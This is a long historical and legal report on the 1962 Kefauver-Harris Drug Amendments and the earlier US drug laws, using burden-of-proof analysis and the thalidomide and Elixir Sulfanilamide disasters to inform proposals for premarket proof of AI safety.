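# The 1962 Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments and the Burden of Proof on Developers, from Drugs to AI Models

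## Burdens of proof in product law, and drug law before 1962

The Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments, a United States law of October 1962, require drug companies to prove that a new medicine works, in addition to an older requirement to show that it is safe. A company may not sell the medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that oversees medicines, has approved it. Congress passed the law after thalidomide, a sedative, had caused birth defects in thousands of children, most of them outside the United States. More recently, people who want AI developers to prove a model safe before releasing it have pointed to the law, often calling for an "FDA for AI".

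The drug law and the AI proposals both set out who has to show what before a risky product is released, and what happens if nobody can show anything. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a paper that compares AI governance with aircraft certification, says that an AI deployment is usually presumed to be fine until something goes wrong. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), on AI and international law, argues that developers should instead carry the burden of proof before they put a product on the market. American drug law has had both rules, and a couple of positions in between.

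### What "burden of proof" covers

The phrase is a loose one. Solum (1994), in *You Prove It! Why Should I?*, pulled apart three things that lawyers mean by it: the duty to bring evidence on an issue at all, the risk of losing if the evidence fails to persuade, and the standard that the evidence has to reach. For products under a regulator it helps to add two more, because the decision-maker is often not a court, and because the product may sit on the shelf, on sale, while everyone argues. That makes five:

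- Who produces the evidence. Somebody has to run the animal tests and pay for them. The law can put this on the seller or on the government. For many goods it puts it on nobody.
- Who has to persuade. This party loses if the evidence falls short. It is usually the same party that produces the evidence, but it need not be: a company might have to hand over its test results while the government still has to show, from those results, that the product is dangerous.
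- To what standard. In the courts this runs from "more likely than not" in most civil cases up to "beyond reasonable doubt" in criminal ones.
- Who decides. It could be a jury, a judge, an agency official or the company itself.
- The default rule, meaning what happens to the product if the regulator does nothing or the evidence is inconclusive.

In an ordinary lawsuit, the default rule hardly needs to be stated separately, because it follows from the burden of proof. If the plaintiff has the burden and there is no evidence, the plaintiff loses, as *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* puts it, and the status quo continues. With a product, the status quo can be that it is on sale or that it is off sale, and the difference matters a great deal.

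### How sure is sure enough

Suppose a product is either good or bad. Releasing a good one brings a benefit B, releasing a bad one does harm H, and keeping it off the market brings zero either way. If p is the probability that the product is bad, then releasing it is worth, on average,

(1 − p) × B − p × H

which is above zero only when p is below B/(B + H).

If B = 1 and H = 9, a bad release does nine times as much harm as a good one does good, and the threshold is 1/10. A product with a 5 percent chance of being bad is worth releasing (0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5), but one with a 20 percent chance is not (0.8 − 1.8 = −1). The rule doesn't require certainty. At 5 percent, one release in twenty goes wrong, but releasing all twenty is still the better policy. The threshold falls as H rises. With B still at 1, it is 1/2 when H is 1 and 1/100 when H is 99.

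A regulator can make a false approval, which lets a harmful or useless product through, or a false refusal, which keeps out a good one. For a given amount of evidence, reducing one error increases the other. As Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) point out in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, a regulator could eliminate false approvals by refusing everything. More evidence can reduce both errors, but gathering it costs money and makes patients wait.

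Montazerhodjat and Lo used American data on the burden of each disease to calculate how strict a drug trial would be if its standard weighed the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting one that works. By convention, trial designers allow a useless drug a 2.5 percent chance of passing. The calculation gave 27.9 percent for pancreatic cancer, because missing a drug that works harms a dying patient with no other treatment much more than trying one that doesn't. It gave 16.6 percent for cirrhosis of the liver and 1.2 percent for prostate cancer, which is stricter than the convention. The exact figures depend on how one weighs side effects against deaths, and a patient, a shareholder and a regulator would each weigh them differently. But it is hard to dispute that a single standard of proof for every disease will be too strict for some and too lax for others.

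(These percentages are not p. They give the chance that a useless drug passes, rather than the chance that a drug which has passed is useless. If half the drugs entering trials were useless, and a drug that works passed 80 percent of the time, then a pass mark of 2.5 percent would leave about 3 percent of the passing drugs useless. A pass mark of 27.9 percent would leave about 26 percent.)

### When nobody has measured p

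That arithmetic requires an estimate of p. For an untested product with the same stakes, B = 1 and H = 9, the threshold is still 0.1, but there is no estimate of p to compare with it.

Solum calls this condition ignorance, as opposed to risk, where one can estimate the odds. There are several strategies for choosing in ignorance, and they can lead to different decisions. One is to assume even odds, which makes p equal to 0.5 and keeps the product off the market. But the odds then depend on how one divides the possibilities. In Solum's example, about ice cream that may be too cold to enjoy, adding a third state, "almost too cold", cuts the chance of "too cold" from a half to a third. Another strategy is to compare worst cases, in which refusal (zero) beats release (−9). A third is to compare best cases, in which release (1) beats refusal (zero). Solum finds no general argument that any of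 these strategies is more rational than the others.

The default rule, then, decides whether the product can be sold, even when the product and the stakes are the same. Suppose neither the government nor the seller has data on p. If anyone may sell the product unless the government shows that p is above 0.1, it goes on sale. It stays off the market if the rule instead requires the seller to show first that p is below 0.1.

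We cannot choose a default here on grounds of accuracy, since nobody knows which one would be wrong more often. Solum looks for other grounds in lawsuits over lost evidence. Suppose a company shreds its old files under a routine policy a few days before a rival sues it, and nobody can say what was in them. A court might still presume that the files would have hurt the company's case, because that is fairer to the rival or because it gives other companies a reason to keep their files.

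The point about incentives applies fairly well to products. A seller who may sell a product without knowing whether it is safe has little reason to pay for a test that could only reveal problems. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* adds a related reason, drawn from Judge Weeramantry's 1995 dissent at the International Court of Justice in New Zealand's case against France over nuclear tests: the party that creates a threat tends to hold most of the information about it. But making the seller prove safety also produces false refusals that nobody sees, because a good product whose maker cannot afford the tests never reaches the market.

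### The 1906 Act: sell first

The U.S. Congress' *Federal Food and Drugs Act 1906* did not require anyone to test a drug or tell the government about it before selling it. Making an adulterated or misbranded drug was a misdemeanour, punishable by a fine of up to $500, a year's imprisonment, or both. David Cavers, a law professor who helped to draft the Act's replacement, explained in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that the FDA had no power to stop even a lethal drug, as long as the drug met its own standard of potency and carried no false label.

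False promises of a cure were even harder to police. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the ban on misbranding did not cover claims about what a drug could treat. Congress extended the ban to these claims a year later with the Sherley Amendment, but only if they were "false and fraudulent", so the government had to prove both that the remedy did not work and that the seller meant to deceive. The maker of a remedy called Banbar was tried under the amendment and acquitted. The FDA later put Banbar in an exhibition of bad products, which a reporter named the "American Chamber of Horrors". All the products in it were legal, according to the FDA's short official history, *1938 Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*.

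The government had to find the evidence and persuade a court with it, and the drug stayed on sale in the meantime. Cavers described the FDA as a policing body "acting after the event". FDA Consumer's *The Story Of The Laws Behind The Labels* (1981) describes the early law as mainly a criminal statute, which protected people by deterrence. Deterrence may work on a seller who suspects that the product is bad, but it has much less effect on one who has never checked.

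In 1933 Rexford Tugwell, the Assistant Secretary of Agriculture, assigned a small group to draft a new law. Cavers thought a licensing system for drugs would have protected consumers far better, but he judged it politically unattainable and doubted that the science was ready. The group had in any case been told to keep the existing policing system. Its bill would have let the FDA act against a drug that was dangerous when used as the label directed, but still only after the drug was on the market. Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a physician, introduced the bill that June. It spent five years in Congress while food, drug and cosmetics makers fought over its terms and most newspapers ignored it.

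### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide was a new and very effective drug against streptococcal infections, and patients had taken it safely as a tablet or a powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the southern states wanted it as a liquid. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as an antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and the company then sent out 633 shipments.

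The victims, many of them children with sore throats, developed kidney failure and died over one to three weeks. Cavers, writing about five months after the new law passed, put the deaths at 73 or more, and perhaps over 90. Later counts are higher, and *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* gives 105. Nearly all of the FDA's 239 field inspectors and chemists traced the bottles through order slips and salesmen, and in one case to a fresh grave where a family had placed the dead man's medicine. They and local officials recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons that the company had distributed, and those missing six gallons had caused the deaths.

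The FDA could seize the stock only because the label was false. "Elixir" implied a solution in alcohol, and this one contained none. Had the company called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no violation to charge. The firm's owner, Samuel Evans Massengill, said, "I do not feel that there was any responsibility on our part," and on the drug's safety, the law in 1937 supported him.

Nobody had measured this product's p, and it was released because release was the default. As Ballentine notes, a few simple animal tests would have exposed the poison, and so would a search of the medical journals, which had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys. The firm was in the best position to find this out but had no legal reason to. Cavers conceded that the disaster might well have happened even if Congress had passed Copeland's bill years earlier, and that the bill would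 only have given the FDA a better ground for seizing the bottles.

### The 1938 Act: sell unless stopped

Copeland responded with a separate bill. As Cavers describes it, the bill would have required anyone selling a drug that was not generally recognised as safe to first obtain a finding that it was "not unsafe for use" from the Secretary of Agriculture, whose department then housed the FDA. This was premarket approval, since the drug could not be sold if the government did not act. The Senate passed the bill in May 1938 without debate, but the final law grew out of a similar and fuller House bill by Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky. Under that law, the drug could be sold if the government did not act.

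President Roosevelt signed the *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* on June 25, 1938. Anyone who wanted to sell a new drug (the sponsor, in this report's terms) now had to file a new drug application with full reports of the investigations into the drug's safety, details of its ingredients and manufacture, samples, and the proposed label. The application took effect automatically on the 60th day after filing unless the Secretary refused it or postponed the date, to the 180th day at the latest, to allow more study. Drugs that had been subject to the 1906 Act were exempt as long as their labels made the same claims about use.

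On paper, the law put the burden of proof on the sponsor, despite the 60-day clock. The Secretary had to refuse an application if the tests were inadequate, if the results did "not show that such drug is safe", or if there was too little information to tell. An application with inconclusive evidence should therefore have been refused. But if the FDA did not act in time, the drug could be sold, so how well patients were protected depended a good deal on whether the agency's reviewers could keep up.

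Once an application had taken effect, the burden moved to the government. To suspend the application, the Secretary had to find that new experience or new tests showed the drug to be unsafe, or that the sponsor had made an untrue statement of a material fact. Inconclusive evidence that would have kept a drug off the market before its application took effect was not enough to remove it afterward.

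The sponsor's duty to supply evidence of safety before sale dates from the 1938 Act, not the 1962 law. That Act did not explicitly require sponsors to show that a drug worked. In the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, agency historian John Swann says officials sometimes reasoned that a particular drug could not be safe unless it was also effective. Otherwise, the government had to challenge false claims of a cure after the drug was on sale. It no longer had to prove fraud, but it still had to prove that the label was "false or misleading in any particular". In 1962, the U.S. Congress added "effectiveness" to the section requiring evidence of safety and stopped drugs from being approved automatically if the government did not object.

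## Thalidomide and the passage of the 1962 law

The rule that a drug must work grew out of an investigation into drug prices. Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee, had become known for his televised hearings on organised crime and had run for vice-president in 1956. According to *Remembering Pharmacy's Past*, from the American Institute of the History of Pharmacy, he then investigated the steel and car industries, and in 1959 he announced that drug companies would be next. By the time Americans learned about thalidomide in the summer of 1962, his drug bill had lost its most ambitious parts and was losing momentum.

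### Prices, patents and worthless drugs

Kefauver chaired the Senate's Subcommittee on Antitrust and Monopoly, which held its first drug hearing on December 7, 1959. The subcommittee spent about two years investigating the industry and most of another year on the resulting bill. In the Senate debate of August 23, 1962, Kefauver explained his theory of the prescription drug market: "he who orders does not buy and he who buys does not order" (Congressional Record, 1962). The doctor picked a brand, and the patient had to pay whatever it cost.

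One of his examples was reserpine, a drug made from the root of an Indian plant. The Swiss company CIBA had offered it to the US government at 52 cents per thousand tablets. CIBA charged $10.50 per thousand in Germany and $39.50 to American druggists, and it suggested that American patients pay $65.83.

The subcommittee also found that doctors were choosing drugs based on bad information. Some advertisements stated that a drug had no adverse effects when it did, and others left out that a drug was addictive. Some drugs might not work, and the 1938 Act gave the FDA no clear ground for refusing a useless drug if it was harmless. Kefauver objected both to the wasted money and to the risk that patients could be hurt, because a doctor who believed the maker's claims might prescribe a useless drug in place of an older one that worked. Abraham Ribicoff, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare,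 whose department by then included the FDA, pointed out that the law had protected livestock better than people. Since 1913, makers of drugs for hogs and other animals had needed to show that their products worked.

The hearings also reflected badly on the FDA. In May 1960 the subcommittee looked into Henry Welch, the head of the agency's antibiotics section. It found that he had received some $280,000, before printing costs, from a medical magazine he half owned. The money came from selling reprints of articles to the companies he was supposed to regulate. Welch resigned at about the time of the hearings.

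Kefauver introduced his bill, S. 1552, on April 12, 1961. It would have made companies show that a new drug was effective, required every drug manufacturer to hold a licence, and made the generic name of a drug as prominent as the brand name. To lower prices, it would also have required the owner of a drug patent to license it after three years to any qualified competitor, for a royalty of up to 8 percent. The drug companies had opposed every proposal during the investigation, but by Kefauver's estimate they now accepted about three-quarters of the bill. The American Medical Association told the subcommittee that it could support none of the bill.

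The subcommittee approved the bill by 5 votes to 3, along party lines. The full Judiciary Committee then sent the three patent sections to its patents subcommittee, which recommended against two of them. The full committee cut all three. President Kennedy did little to defend compulsory licensing. In a letter of April 10, 1962, he endorsed the rest of the bill and said he hoped that further study of licensing would not delay it.

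The bill lost more provisions in the following weeks. James Eastland of Mississippi, the Judiciary Committee's chairman, called a drafting meeting attended by staff and others but no senators. Everett Dirksen of Illinois, the Republican leader, praised him for it. Ribicoff had sent officials to help the committee, but on June 20 he told a House committee that he was unhappy with the resulting amendments. The Judiciary Committee reported the bill on July 19 with weaker controls on manufacturing than Kefauver wanted, and he and four colleagues attached a statement listing the amendments they still meant to offer.

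### Kelsey and the 60-day clock

Chemie Grünenthal, a West German company, began selling thalidomide in October 1957 as a sleeping pill called Contergan. It seemed to have no side effects and no maximum dose. According to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, by the end of the decade companies were marketing it in 46 countries and selling almost as much of it as aspirin. Doctors found that it relieved morning sickness and began recommending it to pregnant women, although nobody had tested it on them.

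In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to sell thalidomide in the United States as Kevadon. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency that year. She was one of seven full-time and four part-time physicians reviewing new drugs, and this was among her first assignments. The evidence of safety in the file was more anecdotal than clinical, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*.

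Under the 1938 Act, the 60-day review period did not start until an application was complete. A reviewer who found a gap could ask the sponsor for more data, and a new 60 days began when the data came in. Kelsey did this repeatedly for more than a year. She only had to point out, before each deadline, that Merrell had not shown thalidomide to be safe, and did not have to show that it was dangerous, which she could not have done in 1960.

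During 1960, German medical journals described nerve inflammation in patients who had taken thalidomide for a long time, and in December the doctor Leslie Florence reported similar symptoms in a letter to the *British Medical Journal*. Kelsey saw the letter and asked Merrell about it. While working on malaria drugs during the war, she had learned that some drugs cross the placenta, and she now wondered what a drug that damaged an adult's nerves might do to a fetus. She asked for evidence that Kevadon was safe in pregnancy. Merrell complained to her superiors, who backed her.

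Doctors who were treating the children identified the cause. Widukind Lenz, a German paediatrician, was investigating a series of babies born with severe malformations, often with shortened or missing arms and legs. He sent questionnaires to the parents and their doctors and found that about a fifth of the mothers had taken thalidomide. When he asked again and named the drug, half of the parents reported it. People can forget taking a sleeping pill, which may partly explain why the link took so long to find. Lenz reported his suspicion to Grünenthal on November 15, 1961, and announced it at a medical meeting five days later. William McBride, an obstetrician in Australia, had independently reached the same conclusion and reported it to the drug's British maker.

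Grünenthal withdrew thalidomide before the end of 1961, and Merrell withdrew its American application in March 1962. The drug had harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, and about 40 percent of them died at birth or soon after.

People at the time disagreed about whether this showed that the 1938 Act worked. Dirksen thought it did, and told the Senate that the FDA had held up thalidomide for a year and a half "within existing law", simply by asking for more information. Helen Taussig, a cardiologist at Johns Hopkins University who wrote about the European cases for *Scientific American* in 1962, was convinced that the American system would have let the drug through. Kefauver had better evidence for Taussig's view than Dirksen had for his. The committee's July report listed drugs that the FDA had cleared but their makers later had to withdraw, after cataracts, blood disorders, kidney disease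 and some deaths. Kefauver said this happened because reviewers had run out of time before they could get the information they needed. Kelsey had to stop Kevadon from being cleared by default again and again, and one missed deadline would have put it on sale.

### Twenty thousand patients without an approval

American patients still received thalidomide because an exemption in the 1938 Act let companies supply a new drug to doctors for investigation before its application took effect. Tantibanchachai reports that Merrell used this exemption to supply more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, and that about 20,000 patients received the drug, at least 207 of them pregnant. *Thalidomide* (Udall, 1962), a report by an Arizona congressman, put the number of doctors at 1,248 and noted that none of this was illegal.

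The FDA did not know about the tests because a company did not have to report them until it felt ready to apply, as the *Rocky Mountain News* complained in an editorial reprinted in the Congressional Record. Doctors also did not have to record who had received the tablets or check on the patients afterward. So when the agency tried to recover the supplies in 1962, the pills could have been in any of thousands of homes.

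The missing records also make it hard to say how many American children the drug harmed. The FDA's usual figure is 17. A 1962 agency survey found nine cases among 3,879 women of childbearing age. Jennifer Vanderbes argues in *Wonder Drug* (2023) that the true number was much higher, and there are good reasons to treat 17 as a minimum. Federal officials were collecting cases for a possible prosecution and did not try to trace every one. Thalidomide does its damage roughly between the third and sixth weeks of pregnancy, when many women do not yet know they are pregnant, so a doctor's list of pregnant patients could easily have missed the women at greatest risk. About 50 Americans who believed the drug had injured them sued in 2011, but the statute of limitations had expired.

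It is harder to blame the review deadline for people's exposure to thalidomide, because Kelsey never let the application take effect and 20,000 people still took the drug. Blocking its sale did not protect people who received it without buying it.

Some of the fault lay with the agency. Dirksen said he had asked George Larrick, the FDA commissioner, whether the agency already had some authority in this field. Larrick agreed that it did but could not tell him why he had not used it. Anthony Celebrezze, who succeeded Ribicoff that summer, announced new regulations within 20 days of taking office, without waiting for Congress. It is fair to criticize Larrick for not using his authority, but regulations of this kind could not fix automatic approval or the problem of drugs that did not work.

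### The bill revived

Kefauver had learned about the birth defects in Europe from Taussig's work, and in July 1962 he alerted the press, hoping to revive his bill. That month, Morton Mintz told Kelsey's story on the front page of *The Washington Post* and presented her as a heroine. The public reacted immediately. Kennedy warned at a press conference that Americans might have thalidomide in their medicine cabinets, and on August 7 he gave Kelsey the government's highest award for civilian employees.

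Kennedy also changed his position on the bill, or at least his urgency about it. In his August 3 *Letter to the Chairman, Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Kennedy, 1962), he sent Eastland amendments to strengthen the bill and urged their adoption. He wrote that they would help assure people that any drug on the market was "safe and effective for its intended use". The committee held new hearings day after day. On August 20, a month after reporting the weaker bill, it unanimously approved a stronger one.

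Thalidomide was an odd argument for requiring proof of effectiveness. It worked very well as a sedative, and the FDA had kept it off the market on safety grounds, which the law already covered. Stricter standards of evidence might have stopped Merrell's application sooner, since it relied on anecdotes, but the disaster came from a side effect that nobody had looked for. The effectiveness rule passed because it was already in Kefauver's bill when the public demanded a drug law.

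The efficacy requirement also changed the FDA's practice less than it changed the law. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the agency, political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that its reviewers were already asking about efficacy in the 1950s. Larrick told Congress in 1964 that they had considered efficacy when the drug was dangerous or the disease was grave.

In the Senate debate, Eastland explained that the committee had worded the new test to avoid rejecting good drugs. He said most experts had often been wrong when they first condemned a new drug, so a drug should not fail merely because doctors disagreed about it. The committee also removed automatic approval. Its earlier version would have extended the government's deadline from 60 days to 180, but the new one kept a drug off the market until the government made a decision. Dirksen played this down, since the FDA could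 always ask for more information. But the change meant that a bad drug would no longer reach the market because an overworked reviewer had not acted in time, though a good drug could now be delayed for the same reason.

The companies would still do the testing. *The Denver Post*, in another editorial reprinted in the Congressional Record, doubted that a company should study the safety of a drug it was about to sell. It favoured a proposal for an independent firm to do the research, with the industry paying and a body such as the American Medical Association in charge. Congress did not take this up. Kefauver did get an amendment through that let the FDA require animal tests before a drug was given to people. He argued that tests on rabbits would have revealed what thalidomide did. Later experiments confirmed that rabbits could show the harm, but a company would have had to give the drug to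 pregnant rabbits and examine their litters.

### The price provisions fail

Kefauver tried once more to address drug prices with an amendment on August 23, which was milder than the provision the committee had cut. It would have required a company to license its patent after three years, for an 8 percent royalty, only if the Federal Trade Commission found that the company was charging druggists more than 500 percent of the drug's research and production costs.

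Eastland called the proposal "a crime against humanity". He said the United States had produced 60 drug breakthroughs since 1940, compared with 29 for Britain, France, West Germany and Switzerland combined, and that Italy, which had no drug patents, had produced none. Roman Hruska of Nebraska called the amendment price-fixing. He quoted a prediction by Vannevar Bush, who had directed American scientific research during the Second World War, that compulsory licences would lead companies to cut back severely on developing new drugs.

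The Italian comparison was weak, because Kefauver was not proposing to abolish patents and a company could avoid licensing by keeping its price below the limit. Kefauver also noted that large companies already licensed drugs to one another for 2 to 5 percent. Bush's warning deserved more attention, since profits on a successful drug have to pay for the ones that fail, but he had been discussing the original provision, which covered every drug patent regardless of price.

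The amendment's opponents also had a procedural argument, which did not require them to defend drug prices. John McClellan of Arkansas, who chaired the patents subcommittee, said that his members needed more time and that the amendment could keep the whole bill from passing. Kenneth Keating of New York explained that the House commerce committee was handling drug legislation, but patents belonged to the judiciary committee, which had never looked at the bill. With so little of the session left, sending the bill there could kill it.

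Marjorie Hunter's *Senate Approves Drug Safety Bill; Vote Unanimous*, in the *New York Times*, reported that the Senate had defeated Kefauver's amendment to drive down prices and passed the bill the same day.

The House was working on a similar bill, which Representative Oren Harris of Arkansas had introduced in May at the FDA's request. The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce held hearings from June 19 to 22, before the scandal, and from August 20 to 23, after it, according to the catalogue record for its *Drug Industry Act of 1962* (1962). The House passed its version on September 27, and negotiators from the two chambers settled the differences. The Senate accepted the result on October 3. The House followed on October 4 by 347 votes to 0, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 87th Congress > House > Vote 226*. The FDA's anniversary article gives October 2 as the date both houses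 passed the law, but the roll call is better evidence. Kennedy signed the bill on October 10 while Kelsey looked on, and handed Kefauver the pen.

Kefauver's main aim had been cheaper drugs, but most of his pricing amendments were gone. The FDA's introduction to its oral history of Theodore Ellenbogen, who had sat with the Senate committee during the drafting, concludes that Congress would probably have passed no law without thalidomide. The week after the signing, Time's *Medicine* (1962) also credited the national shock over thalidomide, rather than Kefauver's three years of investigation, with getting the bill through. The magazine did not expect the law to lower the price of any drug and thought it might raise some prices by a few cents.

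## What the 1962 law required of sponsors

The *Drug Amendments of 1962* (U.S. Congress, 1962), which Kennedy signed into law as Public Law 87-781, mostly edits the 1938 Act, sometimes by only a few words. Sponsors already had to submit full reports of their investigations into whether a drug "is safe for use". Congress added "and whether such drug is effective in use" after those words.

### Approval in place of a deadline

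The 1938 Act let a company sell a new drug once its application was "effective", even if the FDA had never acted on it. The 1962 law required "an approval of an application", which only the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare could give, in practice through the FDA.

The Secretary still had to approve the application or offer the sponsor a hearing within 180 days of filing, or longer if the sponsor agreed. The sponsor then had 30 days to ask for the hearing, which had to start within another 90 days, and the Secretary had to rule within 90 days of the date for final briefs. But Congress attached no consequence to missing any of these dates, and if the Secretary was late, the drug stayed off the market. A sponsor waiting for an answer also could not easily refuse when the FDA asked for more time.

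A sponsor who lost had 60 days to appeal to a federal court of appeals. The court had to accept the Secretary's findings of fact if substantial evidence supported them, a rule Congress kept unchanged from 1938.

### Six grounds for refusal

The Secretary had to refuse an application on any one of six grounds. Four came from the 1938 Act and concerned safety and manufacturing. The 1962 law added the other two, requiring refusal if there was "a lack of substantial evidence" that the drug would do what the sponsor claimed, or if its label was false or misleading in any particular.

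Most of these grounds describe a gap in the sponsor's case, so the FDA could refuse a drug without finding anything wrong with it. But if none of the six applied, the Secretary had to approve the drug. He could not refuse it because it cost too much or because an older drug worked better. Experts had told Kefauver's subcommittee that most new drugs were no improvement on old ones, and companies could keep selling such drugs after 1962.

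### "Substantial evidence"

Lawyers already used "substantial evidence" for the fairly weak standard that courts apply when they review an agency's findings. A former FDA chief counsel, whom the agency historian Suzanne White Junod quotes in *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, placed it between a "scintilla and a preponderance". Congress kept the term but defined it separately for drugs, in one long sentence.

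Under that definition the evidence has to consist of "adequate and well-controlled investigations". Most companies had not been running such studies. William Goodrich, another FDA chief counsel, recalled how a company's physician would leave samples with a local doctor and later get a letter saying that eight patients had tried the drug and "they all got along fine". But patients often recover without any treatment. If 80 percent of people with some illness get better within a week whatever they take, there is a 17 percent chance that all eight patients given a worthless drug will recover in that time (0.8 to the eighth power). A company that left samples of the drug with 100 doctors, who each tried it on eight patients, could expect about 17 of these letters and could put those 17 in its application.

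A controlled trial deals with this by also following similar patients who do not get the drug. Congress did not define "adequate" or "well-controlled", and the FDA did not define them until 1970. According to Junod, however, witnesses had made clear that the terms meant at least a control group, random assignment of patients, and fixed criteria for deciding who had improved. Without random assignment, doctors tend to pick their healthier patients for a new treatment, which makes it look better than it is. The British statistician A. Bradford Hill had used random assignment to test streptomycin against tuberculosis, in a trial published in 1948, when he had too little of the drug for every patient. Three years later, one expert estimated that 45 percent of clinical trials still had no control group.

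The investigations must include clinical studies, meaning studies in people, and the investigators must be experts with the training and experience to judge whether the drug works. That rules out evidence like Goodrich's letters. In *The Upjohn Company v. Robert H. Finch* (1970), the Sixth Circuit reviewed 54 documents that an antibiotics maker had offered, many of them testimonials, and agreed with the FDA that they did not meet the definition.

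The standard of persuasion is much less strict. The law requires that experts "could" conclude "fairly and responsibly" from these investigations that the drug will have its claimed effect. The Senate committee had considered a stricter test, under which a claim would fail unless most experts accepted it. According to its report, quoted in the Fourth Circuit's *Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc. v. Richardson* (1972), the committee rejected that test because responsible experts often disagree about a drug, the same reason Eastland gave in the debate. Suppose ten qualified experts read the same sound trials, and three conclude that the drug works while seven are unconvinced. The drug would fail the stricter test, but it can pass the one Congress adopted if the three have reasoned fairly. The committee listed four ways a claim could fail: the studies were inadequate, they were not well controlled,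 the investigators were unqualified, or nobody could fairly draw the conclusion from the results.

A sponsor had to meet a fairly low standard, but with evidence that was hard to produce. Junod thinks the law's strength came from the requirement for controlled studies, which was a last-minute compromise. The drug companies do not seem to have realised how much they were accepting, but a lawyer for the Secretary's department did, and remarked that the wording "gives us all kinds of power".

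Under the last part of the definition, the drug must have "the effect it purports or is represented to have", and the sponsor decides what effect to claim. The definition sets no minimum size for that effect.

For safety, Congress kept the 1938 wording, "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable". This is vaguer than the new standard for effectiveness, but it is more demanding in one respect. As scientists invent new methods, sponsors may have to use them, so a sponsor in 1970 might have to run a safety test that did not exist in 1960.

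### Taking a drug off the market

The 1938 Act already allowed the government to order drugs off the market if it could show they were unsafe, so Junod is not quite right that the 1962 law gave the FDA this power for the first time. The 1938 Act did not cover drugs that were merely ineffective, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware pointed out in *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson* (1970).

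Congress made it easier to withdraw a drug's approval on safety grounds and allowed withdrawal for lack of effectiveness. The Secretary had to withdraw approval if new clinical experience or new tests, together with the original file, left the drug "not shown to be safe". He also had to withdraw it if new information left the drug without substantial evidence that it worked. The government had to present new information first, but the sponsor then had to make its case again on the whole record. The Secretary could also withdraw approval if a company repeatedly failed to keep the required records, or did not fix its factory or its label after a written warning.

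The sponsor had a right to notice and a hearing before the approval could be withdrawn, so in most cases the drug stayed on sale during the dispute. But if the Secretary found "an imminent hazard to the public health", he could suspend the approval immediately and hold the hearing afterwards. Congress did not let him delegate this decision, so a member of the cabinet, or whoever was acting in his place, had to take responsibility for it.

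Here are the two laws side by side, using the five parts of a burden of proof:

| | 1938 Act | 1962 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who produces the evidence | The sponsor, on safety | The sponsor, on safety and effectiveness, with further reports after sale begins |
| Who has to persuade | The sponsor before sale; the government afterwards, by showing that the drug is unsafe | The sponsor before sale; afterwards the government must bring new evidence, but the sponsor loses if the full record no longer supports the drug |
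| To what standard | Adequate tests by all reasonably applicable methods, with results that show safety | The same for safety; substantial evidence for effectiveness |
| Who decides | The Secretary, with an appeal to a federal district court | The Secretary, with an appeal to a federal court of appeals |
| Default rule | On sale after 60 days, or up to 180 if the Secretary postpones the date | Off sale until the Secretary approves; then on sale until he withdraws approval |

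### Testing a drug in people

A ban on unproven drugs creates a difficulty, because a sponsor cannot prove that a drug works in people without giving it to people. The 1938 exemption, which Merrell used for thalidomide, covers drugs "intended solely for investigational use" by qualified experts. It is one sentence at the end of section 505 in the copy of the Act from the Farm-to-Consumer Legal Defense Fund (2018).

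The 1962 law let the Secretary attach conditions to the exemption. He could ask for reports of laboratory and animal tests before anyone took the drug. He could make the sponsor get each doctor's signed agreement to supervise the patients and not pass the drug on to other doctors or clinics. He could also make the sponsor keep records of the results and report them to the government.

Senator Jacob Javits of New York was troubled that so many people had taken thalidomide without knowing it was experimental. Some of the doctors the FDA surveyed had been confused about this too. Javits sponsored a further condition, which the Secretary was required to impose. Investigators had to tell patients that a drug was under investigation and obtain their consent. Junod describes the rule as covering all research subjects, but the law's text contains a wide exception. The doctor running the trial could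 skip consent if he thought it "not feasible" or, in his professional judgment, against the patient's interests.

The FDA had proposed trial rules of its own on August 10, 1962, two months before Kennedy signed the law, and it issued regulations in January 1963. Under this system a sponsor first files a notice, which people in the industry call an IND, for "investigational new drug". The notice includes the results of the animal tests, a description of how the company makes the drug, and a plan for the first human study. Trials then usually go through three phases, which the FDA defined in regulations and Congress did not mention:

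- Phase 1 is the first use in people, usually 20 to 80 patients or volunteers. It mainly shows what side effects appear at what dose.
- Phase 2 is the first controlled test of whether the drug works against a particular condition, usually in no more than a few hundred patients.
- Phase 3 involves several hundred to several thousand patients. It should produce enough data to weigh the drug's benefits against its risks and to write the label.

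The order of the phases limits the harm a bad drug can do before anyone knows it is bad. Few people take the drug while its risks are mostly unknown, and the results of each phase have to justify giving it to more people in the next.

Robert Temple, a senior FDA official whom Bren interviewed, said that most people in 1962 did not know how to run a controlled trial. The FDA gave sponsors little help at first. According to Junod, officials worried that they could not judge a study neutrally if they had helped design it, so a sponsor often learned what the agency wanted from a letter refusing its application. The agency later decided that this wasted everyone's time and began to advise on trial design.

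### The label, the factory and the advertisement

After the trials, the sponsor files its new drug application, and FDA reviewers check the evidence against the proposed label. Before 1962, the agency could recommend a warning but had no authority to decide a label's wording. The 1962 law let the FDA refuse an application if the label was misleading, so the sponsor needed the agency to accept the label's text as well as the drug.

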